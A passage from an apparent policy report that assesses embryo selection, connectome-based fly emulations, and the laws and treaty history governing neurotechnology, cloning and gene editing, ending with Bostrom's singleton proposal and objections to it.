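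In practice, parents would usually gain even less. Many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos after a round of treatment, and the highest-scoring one may fail to implant. With five embryos and an *r* of 0.2, the gain is about 2.5 points. Karavani and colleagues (2019) reported a similar gain in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*.

A family also can't count on the average gain of 3.3 points. Most of the difference in IQ between siblings still can't be predicted, so a child selected from ten embryos would have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling only about 59 percent of the time.

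Shulman and Bostrom's largest estimates depend on a technology that does not exist for humans. If scientists could make eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, they could breed several generations in a laboratory before any child was born. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of five generations might add up to 65 points. A predictor with an *r* of 0.2 would add much less, and its accuracy would probably fall as the embryos became less like the people whose genes scientists used to build it.

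### Whether other people's choices increase demand

The argument that enhancement leads to a race assumes that people want enhancement more when others have it. *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (Meyer et al., 2023) tested this in a survey of 6,823 Americans. The survey described a free service that would raise a child's chance of attending one of the top 100 colleges from 3 percent to 5 percent. Thirty-eight percent said they were more likely than not to use the service if it was embryo screening, 28 percent if it was gene editing, and 68 percent if it was a course that prepares children for entrance tests.

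The researchers also told some respondents that 10 percent of people in their position used the screening service, and told others that 90 percent did. Those who heard the higher figure were more willing to use it themselves. This supports one step in the race argument, that early adopters can draw in people who would otherwise have refused.

It does not show that fear of falling behind caused the difference. A respondent might reason that something 90 percent of parents use must be safe, or might want to be normal. Places at top colleges are limited, so when many parents improve their children's odds, much of the gain cancels out. A better test would offer some respondents an advantage in a competition and others a benefit that does not depend on anyone else, such as better health. If fear of falling behind is the cause, news of other people's choices should affect the first group more.

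The respondents were also answering a hypothetical question about their own families. A health ministry deciding whether to match a rival country's subsidies for embryo selection would have other motives and much more time to think.

### What a fly's wiring can show

The fruit fly is the most advanced test case in emulation research. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium completed a connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. A larger connectome, of a male fly, followed on 3 September 2026, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Google Research produced it with the Janelia Research Campus and others over a decade (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can trace signals from the eyes to the neurons that move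 the legs. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the human labour at the equivalent of 44 years, even with AI doing much of the tracing.

Turning such a map into a moving picture of brain activity takes surprisingly little extra information. Philip Shiu and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a very simple model of the earlier brain map. Each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly loses the charge it has gathered, and sends a signal when it reaches a threshold. Every neuron has the same settings. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

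*w* = *k* × *s* × *A*

where *A* is the number of synapses (contact points) from *j* to *i*, *s* is +1 if *j* excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and *k* is one constant for the whole brain. A neuron with 20 synapses onto another therefore has four times the influence of a neuron with five. When Shiu's team activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts for feeding.

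A second group, led by Janne Lappalainen, built a model of part of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the activity in 50 versions of the model agreed almost entirely with recordings from 26 studies of living flies. This is good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about what neurons do.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, argues that the fly is a favourable case because fly brains differ little between individuals and their wiring largely determines what they do. In a mammal's cortex, function depends much more on learning. Giving every neuron the same settings, as Shiu's team did, is therefore less likely to work in a brain that depends on fine differences acquired over a lifetime.

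### Eon's virtual fly

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced on X that his company had uploaded a fruit fly. In the announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) credited the upload with "91% behavior accuracy". A video showed a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean itself and then feeding, while lights representing its neurons flashed beside it.

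Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the loop connecting Shiu's model, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, to an existing simulated body with 87 joints. When the fly's leg touches virtual sugar, software activates the taste neurons in the brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds. Software then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body, and the body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next.

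The brain model produced only signals such as "forward" or "turn", and a separate controller, already trained to imitate a walking fly, turned them into leg movements. A real fly has more than 1,000 command neurons that carry such signals, and Eon used only a few. Eon also chose by hand how strongly each one should affect the body. The simulated fly's visual neurons were active in the video but had little influence on its behaviour.

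Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that about 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and that Eon simulated none of them. The video would have looked much the same if the whole brain model had been replaced by a short script that made the fly clean itself if there was dust, eat if there was sugar, and otherwise walk.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) attached the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to a simulated fly's body. They trained a separate network to translate the worm's neural activity into leg movements, and the fly walked. A walking body is therefore poor evidence that the brain attached to it is a faithful copy.

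Brunton and colleagues did not test a randomly connected network in the worm experiment, though they expected one to work equally well. Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* for the journal *eLife* asked for that test and noted that worms also move rhythmically, so their neurons may have supplied something useful for walking. Brunton and colleagues also used training to find the link between brain and legs, whereas Eon says it set its links by hand. Preserving Hope's script is the more direct objection to Eon's fly.

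Shiu, who now works at Eon, largely accepts the criticism. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he said the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has argued that uploading has different levels. Preserving Hope replies that by this standard, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, as was any model that used real wiring.

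Eon Systems says its model largely lacks learning, changes in connections, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Learning is the most important of these omissions. A real fly that has just eaten responds differently to sugar, and one that has received a shock along with a smell will avoid that smell later. Eon's fly cannot form such a memory because experience does not alter its connections. The same gap in knowledge makes it hard to predict when a human brain could be emulated.

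Researchers have made some progress in understanding how other animals learn. Januszewski and Jain describe a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a wiring map with other data to explain how one part of its hindbrain learns to predict sensations. Their team has also released preliminary data on both the wiring and the activity of a single young zebrafish's brain, which modellers can use to test their models.

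### Two days from brain map to computer game

Hobbyists began using the male fly's connectome almost at once. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026) that graduate student Evan Sinclair Smith showed a simulated fly in *Minecraft* on 5 September, two days after the release. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* dates a *Doom* version by Alex Wormuth to 6 September and a *Super Mario 64* version by Jessica Paquette to 7 September. Within two weeks, people also had the simulated fly parking cars, slicing kebabs and trading.

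Wormuth's program used each frame of *Doom* to stimulate the fly's sensory neurons and converted the resulting activity into game controls. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) explains that the program also stimulated two dopamine-releasing neurons whenever the player took damage, so that the fly might learn to avoid damage. A living fly can learn from dopamine because it changes the strength of particular connections, but in a simulation the programmer has to supply the rule for those changes. Paquette's Mario jumped around and repeatedly ran into walls.

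Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations did not show a complete path from sensation to movement through the fly's own circuits. The creator of a version that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said it was trained too heavily on one song and could not play others, which means it made little use of what it saw. Other programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself until it gave the right output. In those cases, the performance could come almost entirely from the added training rather than the fly's wiring.

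One hobbyist project measured where the simulation fails. In a real fly, the first cells in the visual pathway pass on smoothly varying signals, but the standard model assumes that every neuron sends separate pulses. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) reports that the signal therefore dies out early, and that later visual neurons fire about 0.9 times a second whatever picture the simulated fly sees. The project gets around this by having ordinary software detect motion and feed the result into neurons further along.

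From there, the real wiring produced useful responses. Motion in one direction made the steering neuron on the left fire 26 times a second and the one on the right only twice. An approaching object made the fly's main escape neuron fire 132 times a second. But any strong input also set off a group of about 410 neurons that then fired 400 times a second and never stopped, because the model's neurons do not tire.

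The whole simulation runs about 1.5 times faster than real time on a gaming graphics card. Once a map is public, anyone with a decent home computer can run a simple model of it. This fits Benson-Tilsen's warning that other people will use partial results before anyone completes an emulation. So far, though, these users have had to add their own software or training to get even modest performance in old games, which ordinary AI plays far better. The fly data offers little support for his claim that partial emulations would make AI more capable.

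### From small effects to large ones

Today's small effects have different implications for the future of each technology. There is least reason to expect large effects later from stimulants. People have taken amphetamines for most of a century, and the best recent evidence shows little or no gain in healthy adults. A much better drug is possible, but it would have to work differently, and studies of present drugs cannot show whether such a drug exists.

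In the formula for embryo selection, the gain is the product of three terms, so doubling the accuracy doubles the gain for any number of embryos. Repeating the selection over several generations would add to the gain. Progress in each of these can be measured years in advance, and a selected child still needs about two decades to grow up, so governments would have plenty of warning.

A small average gain can also matter more at the extremes. In a group with an average IQ of 100, about one person in 740 scores above 145. If selection raised the average by 3.3 points and left the spread unchanged, about one in 370 would. If only a tenth of a country's parents used selection, the country would have about 10 percent more such people, and its average would rise by a third of a point. A government willing to wait a long time for results might be interested, but a gain this small would not make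 a rival fear sudden defeat.

Progress with implants is harder to extrapolate. Adding electrodes should make speech decoding faster and more accurate, but the goal so far has been to recover words that a healthy brain already produces. A device that improved reasoning would have to supply something the brain does not produce, and nobody knows which signals would do that. Speeding up decoding from 32 words a minute to 150 would therefore be little evidence that implants can make people think better.

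Brain emulation might go from useless to very useful with few intermediate stages, because a model that cannot learn can do almost no jobs, however many neurons it contains. Judging the technology by how well simulated flies play *Doom* might therefore miss how close it is to being useful. A more informative test is whether a simulated animal can learn something new and remember it the next day, as the living animal would. If a simulated fly passed that test, researchers would still have to show that the same methods work in a mammal, whose behaviour depends much more on learning.

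## The record of laws, state programmes and earlier attempts at restraint

Most working devices treat patients or read weak signals through the scalp, so most existing rules cover medical safety and brain data. Governments have agreed on some international principles, but no treaty limits how far or how fast a country may enhance its people. No government has yet set rules for human emulations.

### International recommendations

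The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich democracies, issued the first international standard. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* (2019) sets out nine principles for neurotechnology in health, including safety testing, protecting personal brain data and watching for misuse. Governments that sign up, companies and laboratories should all promote these principles, but they face no penalty for ignoring them. The only follow-up is a progress report to the OECD's governing council within five years and at least every ten years after that. The OECD's *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024) offers governments practical help.

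The OECD recommendation defines neurotechnology to include procedures that "emulate" a person's neural systems, but none of its nine principles deals with an emulation once it is running, such as who may copy or delete it. The principle on misuse covers intrusive surveillance and the manipulation of brain states, which are Rafferty's main fears about dictators with brain implants. That principle does not mention armies, and neither China nor Russia is an OECD member.

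UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, has a much wider membership, which includes China. Its 194 member states adopted their own recommendation in November 2025. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO's guide, *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, governments should ensure that workers use neurotechnology only by choice and can stop at any time. Governments should not use it to enforce political conformity, and healthy children should not use it to perform better at school.

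Under the UNESCO text, governments should also prohibit direct or indirect pressure on people to enhance themselves, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* explains. They should ban enhancements that undermine dignity, identity or equal opportunity, and decide which others to allow and on what conditions. The text is not legally binding, but UNESCO's earlier recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act, so binding rules may follow.

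These provisions could stop an employer from requiring an implant for a job. They would do less about unintended pressure, such as when an unenhanced worker sees enhanced colleagues win every promotion. They also do little about rivalry between states. UNESCO's members endorsed the peaceful use of neurotechnology in general terms, and the United States announced in 2025 that it would leave the organization at the end of December 2026.

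### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv ruling

Chile has gone further than any other country by protecting brain activity in its constitution. Its Congress adopted the amendment, Law 21.383, in October 2021. The amendment requires the law to protect brain activity and the information derived from it.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped initiate the amendment, brought the first case to test it. He sued Emotiv, a San Francisco company that sold Insight, a headset that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The Supreme Court ruled on 9 August 2023 (analysed in Cornejo-Plaza, 2024). According to ArentFox Schiff's *Neural Rights*, the court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told Chile's public health institute and customs service to make sure the headset complied with the law. Emotiv had not registered the headset, so the device had no customs certificate.

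The ruling shows that a national court can enforce brain-data rights against a foreign company that sells to its residents. But the plaintiff knew the law unusually well, and the headset was an ordinary consumer product. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that the constitution does not establish who supervises the scores and profiles that software derives from brain signals, or what remedies people have if a company misuses this information. A secret government programme would be much harder to challenge, because its subjects might not know what it had recorded.

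### American state laws and the MIND Act

In the United States, legal protection for neural data depends on the state where a person lives. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* lists five state laws by mid-2026, in Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. Delaware's governor signed a sixth on 2 September, according to the Governor of Delaware's *Legislative Advisories #57* (2026). From January 2027, companies there will need a person's opt-in consent to process neural data, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*.

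Most of these laws extend an existing consumer privacy act, which Collins (2026), in *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, describes as the usual approach. Such acts regulate businesses that handle personal data, so they offer little protection against an army or a police force. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) calls Montana's law the most extensive of the first four because it has detailed requirements for express consent to collecting and disclosing data and to using it in marketing and research.

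The Vermont Legislature's *H.814* (2026), which the governor approved on 18 May 2026, lists individual rights, including freedom of thought and protection from unauthorized manipulation of brain activity. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026), a review of that year's bills, reports that state attorneys general would enforce most of them, while a few in Illinois and Vermont would also have let individuals sue.

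California added a workplace law, AB 1883, on 30 September 2026. It bars employers from using AI surveillance tools that infer emotions or collect neural data. Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026) notes exemptions for some work under federal law or federal contracts and for some aircraft developers. Defence contractors may therefore fall outside the law, although they have more reason than most employers to monitor their staff's alertness.

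Congress has passed no comparable law. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act only case by case against companies that use neural data unfairly or deceptively. The FTC also cannot directly regulate medical devices, according to the same paper. In September 2025, three Democratic senators introduced the *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (MIND Act), which would give the FTC a year to study the subject and recommend rules.

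The bill would also limit what federal agencies may do. After the FTC's report, the White House would have 180 days to write guidance on neurotechnology and another 60 days to make it binding. Agencies would have to comply a year later. With the year allowed for the study, the limits could take effect about two years and eight months after the bill became law. They would apply to the Defense Department, since the bill uses a legal definition of "agency" that excludes the military mainly when operating in the field in wartime. The FTC would also have to recommend standards for "computational models of the brain" and consider whether the United States should restrict exports of neurotechnology.

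According to PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*, the bill was still in committee around mid-2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### China's ethics rules

The *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024) are non-binding guidelines from China's National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, a Chinese Communist Party body. They distinguish restorative interfaces, which help patients recover lost functions, from augmentative ones, which enhance healthy people. They say researchers should focus on restorative devices but may explore ways to improve attention, sleep or memory "to a certain extent" if the benefit is clear and regulation is strict. They also say regulators should control the use of interfaces in education, employment and other competitive settings to keep competition fair.

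This responds more directly to an enhancement race than anything in American law, but it applies only to competition inside China. The section on augmentative research covers only devices worn outside the body, so implants in healthy people have no rules of their own, although the general requirements for safety and consent would still apply.

A separate regulation has more force. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* requires an ethics review for several kinds of research, including invasive brain-computer interfaces and the genetic engineering of human germ cells. A review can stop a reckless trial, but it does not limit how many approved projects the country runs or how quickly they advance.

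This table shows which subjects each instrument covers.

| | Privacy | Consent | Enhancement | Military use | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation | Yes | Yes | No | No | In the definition only |
| UNESCO recommendation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Peaceful use, in general terms | No |
| Chile's constitution | Yes | Left to other laws | No | No | No |
| US state laws | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
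| MIND Act (not passed) | To be studied | To be studied | No | Limits on federal agencies | Study of brain models |
| China's guidelines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The gaps are largest in the two right-hand columns, which matter most to the strategic arguments. This is partly because of timing, since legislators respond to products people can buy. But governments already fund military neurotechnology, and they have been much more willing to restrict headset makers than their own armies.

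### Government programmes in China and the United States

Some of the bodies that regulate brain-computer interfaces in China also promote them. In 2025 the industry ministry and six other bodies, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, issued a plan for the industry. It called for breakthroughs in key technologies by 2027 and for two or three globally influential companies by 2030. The ministry and the academy had also helped write the regulation on ethics reviews.

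The academy has since made interfaces a priority in its own plan for 2026 to 2030, but it has not published a budget or milestones for them, according to Inside BCI's *Chinese Academy of Sciences names brain-computer interfaces a priority field* (2026). China Daily's *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (2026) describes plans to pilot China's flagship system in qualified top hospitals nationwide by 2027, as part of an effort to make the industry self-reliant. Zhang's *China sets up BCI standardization working group amid commercialization push* (2026) reports that the industry ministry announced a working group on technical standards in November 2026, with eight teams, one of which covers safety governance.

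These aims are mainly medical, although the 2025 plan also promotes consumer products and devices that warn when people in dangerous jobs are about to faint. China Economic Net's *China’s Brain-Computer Interface Ambitions Meet the Test of Reality* (2026) suggests that the industry's hardest task may be proving that its devices bring patients lasting benefits, which would matter little to a government mainly interested in enhanced soldiers.

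Some Chinese research on brain-computer interfaces has non-medical aims. *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined scientific papers in this area, including work relevant to cognitive augmentation. Such papers can show what researchers are studying, but not whether the technology works outside a laboratory or whether an army uses it.

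American military research has had both medical and enhancement aims. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) created its Restoring Active Memory programme to help service members with brain injuries, and funded the memory-implant trials by Ezzyat, Hampson and their colleagues. Its Targeted Neuroplasticity Training programme used nerve stimulation to try to help healthy personnel learn skills such as foreign languages faster.

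In 2018 DARPA announced another programme for healthy people, Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology, to develop devices that could read from and write to the brain without surgery. Able-bodied service members would use them to control drones or cyber defences. DARPA funded six teams in 2019. Neither programme for healthy personnel is known to have put equipment into service, so they are better evidence of the military's aims than of its capabilities.

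The United States has also tried to slow China down. In October 2021 the Commerce Department asked for comments on possible export controls for brain-computer interfaces. Two months later it restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its research institutes, citing work that included "purported brain-control weaponry". It published no evidence that such weapons existed. Hanson warned that talk of a technological war can help start one, and a public accusation like this could persuade both governments that they are already in one. Export controls also do nothing to slow American research.

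### Private investment

Investors are adding to the pressure. Smedley (2025) reports that investment in neurotechnology rose by 700 percent between 2014 and 2021. Three American companies have since announced large funding rounds.

| Company | Announced | Amount | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | June 2025 | $650 million | Restore patients' independence, and later "unlock human potential" |
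| Synchron | November 2025 | $200 million | Help people with paralysis, using a device placed in a blood vessel |
| Merge Labs | January 2026 | $252 million | Connect biological and artificial intelligence to increase human ability |

Synchron's aim is medical. Neuralink, founded by Elon Musk and others, plans to start with patients and move on to everyone else. Merge Labs has aimed from the outset to enhance people's abilities. Its founders include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and its investors include OpenAI. It plans to use molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes, because few healthy people would accept wires in their brains. When it announced its funding, it was a research laboratory with no product to sell.

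Investors are betting that enhancement will eventually sell, though the recent trials give little reason to expect it soon. This funding also gives the companies a motive to oppose limits on enhancement. Neuralink can meet every requirement for patients and still gain surgical experience, data and better hardware for its later aim of enhancement.

### The treaty on human cloning that failed

Governments have tried before to agree on limits to what scientists may do with human beings. After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries banned reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against it. Agreement looked easy because hardly any government wanted to defend the practice.

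The negotiators disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists clone a human embryo and take stem cells from it within about two weeks, without starting a pregnancy. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to prohibit both research and reproductive cloning. Belgium, Britain, China and others wanted to prohibit only reproductive cloning and let each country decide about research cloning. In November 2003 the UN's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter.

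In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead of the treaty, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Only 44 percent of the UN's 191 members voted for it. The declaration called on members to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it was incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Governments that saw no such conflict in research cloning could continue to allow it, as Britain did. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol bans reproductive cloning, but it binds only the European states that ratified it.

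No global treaty bans human cloning, but nobody is known to have cloned a baby. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced that it had produced one. Comparing the child's DNA with that of the person she was supposedly cloned from would have settled the question, but Clonaid never let independent scientists test her.

This restraint came from the high risks and small benefits of cloning people, not from the declaration. The Scottish team had made 277 attempts to produce Dolly, so cloning a person would probably have meant many failed pregnancies and damaged children. Success would have brought a country almost nothing, since a clone takes as long to grow up as anyone else and may not share the original's talents. In the earlier model of rival countries, *n* was clearly negative and *r* was close to zero, so governments had no reason to defect. They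 fought over research cloning because they expected useful medicine and scientific prestige from it.

### He Jiankui and heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change on. In 2015 the organizers of an international scientific summit agreed that it would be irresponsible to create children this way until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and there was broad public agreement. Chinese guidelines had forbidden it since 2003, but neither the guidelines nor the summit agreement carried a serious penalty.

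The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went ahead anyway, recruiting couples in which the man had HIV and editing their embryos to disable *CCR5*, a gene that most strains of the virus need to enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019. The medical benefit was very small, because clinics can already wash sperm to keep the father's HIV from infecting the child. He probably had more to gain from fame and from raising China's scientific prestige.

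He Jiankui kept his project secret throughout the pregnancy. In November 2018 a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found documents about it in a Chinese trial registry and published the story, and He Jiankui then announced the births. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none warned the public in time. Voluntary norms among scientists therefore failed to stop him or to make the scientists he had confided in report him.

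The Chinese state acted only after He Jiankui had carried out his gene-editing experiment. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen found that He and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and practised medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. China later changed its criminal code to cover the implantation of edited or cloned embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. These penalties probably deter scientists in China, who could lose their careers and freedom.

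In March 2019, before the trial, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium of perhaps five years, in which each government would promise to allow no births from edited embryos. Afterwards, a country that wanted to proceed would announce its plans and consult others for about two years. No group of governments adopted the plan. That June, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry said it was too early, and he did not go ahead.

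In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using genetically edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country expressly permitted the practice. The United States has no outright ban, but Congress adds a clause to its yearly spending laws that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial involving such a pregnancy.

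By late 2025 at least three American start-ups were working on heritable editing or preparing to. Preventive had raised about $30 million from investors including Altman and Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It said it wanted to prevent inherited disease and would not start trials unless research showed that editing was safe. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had looked for places where embryo editing was legal, including the United Arab Emirates. Manhattan Genomics also emphasized disease, while Bootstrap Bio was interested in enhancement as well. None of the three had announced a pregnancy. Earlier that year, three organizations in the cell and gene therapy field had called for a ten-year moratorium, which would bind the companies only if governments adopted it.

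### Definitions and medical uses

The cloning talks failed because the word "cloning" covered both a practice that nearly everyone opposed and another that several countries wanted. A treaty on "brain enhancement" or "emulation" would face the same difficulty. An emulated mouse, a model of a patient's epilepsy and a copied soldier could all count as brain emulations, but few governments would give up emulated mice and epilepsy models to stop the copying of soldiers.

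Definitions that are too narrow cause other problems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* compares the first four state laws and shows that each defines neural data differently. Connecticut protects only data from the central nervous system, which excludes data from a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm, while Montana also protects data from the peripheral nerves. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues for rules based on how people use the data, partly to protect basic research.

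Emulation exposes a larger gap. Montana's law and the MIND Act both define neural data as information obtained by measuring the activity of the nervous system. A connectome comes from a dead brain, which has no activity to measure, so the most complete record anyone could make of a person's mind might not count as neural data. The OECD's definition of personal brain data is better because it includes the brain's structure. Legislators could close the gap by adding "structure" to their definitions, and they would probably meet little opposition if they did so before anyone has a valuable human scan.

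Medical uses make enhancement hard to separate from treatment. He Jiankui presented his gene-editing experiment as HIV prevention, and the gene-editing start-ups emphasize inherited disease. The medical need for brain-computer interfaces is much more convincing, since no other treatment lets some paralysed people speak. A ban on implants would hurt those patients, but allowing their treatment also brings in funding for most of the research that enhancement would need. Restricting the purposes for which implants may be used is fairer to patients, though harder to enforce. In the United States, doctors may generally use an approved device for purposes that the regulator has not approved.

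### Detection, jurisdiction and unequal gains

Breaking a rule benefits the rule-breaker on average whenever the gain *g* is greater than *p* × *F*, where *p* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the penalty. If cheating is worth 1, as in the first example of two rival countries, and inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the penalty must be above 10 to deter cheating. He eventually faced a substantial penalty, but when he began he could reasonably have expected praise.

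His case was discovered only because of public documents and his wish for recognition. A commercial clinic would also find it hard to stay completely secret because it needs customers, but a military laboratory needs neither customers nor recognition. Inspectors could detect a project to scan a human brain by looking for unusually large orders of microscopes, as they look for centrifuges in a nuclear programme, but only until the scan was finished.

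Jurisdiction is a bigger problem when the customer can travel than it was for Chile, where Emotiv wanted to sell its product. A couple who cannot legally have an edited embryo at home might fly to a country that permits it and return with a child, and no decent government would punish the child. An emulation could move even more easily, since its owner could run it in a foreign data centre and sell its work over the internet. A country could forbid its companies to buy that work but would struggle to tell which work an emulation had done.

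States would also gain unequally from emulations. In the cloning talks, countries with strong research programmes had the most to lose from a broad ban and led the opposition. A country with an ageing workforce and many data centres would gain much more from copied workers than a poor country with plenty of young people. The first would want permission to copy, while the second might want a ban or a share of the profits. A rule that treats both identically would therefore disadvantage one of them far more, probably the one most able to build emulations.

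### Where the comparisons break down

The record on cloning and genome editing is encouraging. Nearly thirty years after Dolly the sheep, there is no confirmed cloned child and there are only three publicly known edited ones. But both technologies affect one child at a time, so a state that discovers a rival's programme has years to respond before the children grow up. It would not have that time if the rival had a finished emulation. Embryo selection is much more like cloning and genome editing, so their record is a better guide to it than to emulation.

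Public feeling also differs. Many people find it repugnant to experiment on a future child, who cannot consent, and this made restraint popular even where the law was weak. An adult who volunteers for an implant does not provoke that reaction, particularly if the implant lets them speak again. Emulations might provoke either sympathy or fear, and a government that regarded them as mere software might see no reason for restraint.

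The most important difference is that no army thought cloned babies would help it win a war. He wanted recognition and the start-ups want customers, so courts and regulators can reach them. Biological weapons are a closer comparison for a technology that armies want. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its full scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspectors, and Soviet leaders expected the United States to be cheating too.

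## Designs for coordinated development and the case against them

A plan for developing brain emulations jointly needs inspectors who can detect cheating and an authority that can stop it, both of which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Proposals range from a single world authority to conditions on research grants.

### A singleton that steers evolution

Bostrom proposed a singleton because he feared that competition might eliminate the minds most worth having. To prevent that, he considered having a government either stop harmful kinds of mind from ever appearing or change the rules of competition so that they do not win.

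Bostrom thought that trying to prevent harmful types of mind from appearing would fail. Learning, enhancement and the mixing of modules can all change minds unpredictably, so a government could be certain of preventing them only by banning experimentation and enhancement and freezing society as it is. Even that would come too late, because some people alive today would gladly upload, copy themselves as often as possible and give up all leisure to do so, and he saw no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He thought bans could still help in particular cases, such as against AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

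Changing the rules is more promising, because laws and customs already affect who prospers. A government could tax emulations that outsource their mental functions to external modules and subsidize those that keep a capacity for play. Bostrom preferred this to a ban because outsourcing may be the most efficient way to do many tasks. If outsourced accounting adds $100 to output and outsourced conversation adds $5, a ban on both loses $105. A $10 tax on each ends only the outsourced conversation, which loses $5 and raises $10 for the subsidy.

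One country could do this alone, but it would grow more slowly than rivals that cared only about output. Competition between countries would then favour the minds that the country had held back at home. If two economies start out equal, and one doubles every month while the other doubles every 1.05 months because of its taxes, the second will have about 12 percent of their combined output after five years. If the doubling times were 20 and 21 years instead, the same decline would take 1,200 years. Bostrom added that a country that foresaw this might abandon its policy before it had lost anything.

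The argument therefore depends on how fast an emulation economy would grow, which is Hanson's least certain estimate, and on what happens to a country that falls behind. A small economy that can defend itself may keep its way of life for a long time, as many small countries do now. A singleton is necessary only if the leading economies would eventually conquer or buy out everyone else, or if a shrinking share of the world's resources would itself be a disaster.

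A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers or an overwhelmingly powerful machine. Bostrom also included a widely shared moral code, provided it was stable and could enforce itself. He thought a singleton could leave daily life largely alone and permit experiments, since it could always intervene later. Better surveillance or lie detection might help one form, as might diplomacy or a series of disasters. Before settling space, a singleton would need a way to ensure that every colony kept the singleton's basic laws and passed them on.

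It is hard to see how such an authority could both leave people alone and catch cheats, because it can tax certain kinds of mind only if it knows which minds are running. Bostrom's taxes would therefore need at least as much inspection as the minimum wage that Hanson and Hughes debated.

### Whether a world authority would turn bad or decay

Bostrom himself raised the most serious objection, which is that a singleton would reduce some risks but could increase others, including the risk that "an oppressive regime could become global and permanent". He left open whether anyone should promote a singleton now, even if only a singleton could prevent the disaster he described.

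Hanson raises further doubts in *Will World Government Rot?*. He accepts that world government can widen trade, deal with global problems and suppress war. But it has to cover very different populations, which makes internal conflict more likely. Without outside rivals, its leaders can spend more effort on dividing the spoils, silencing critics and entrenching themselves. A single bad decision could harm everyone at once.

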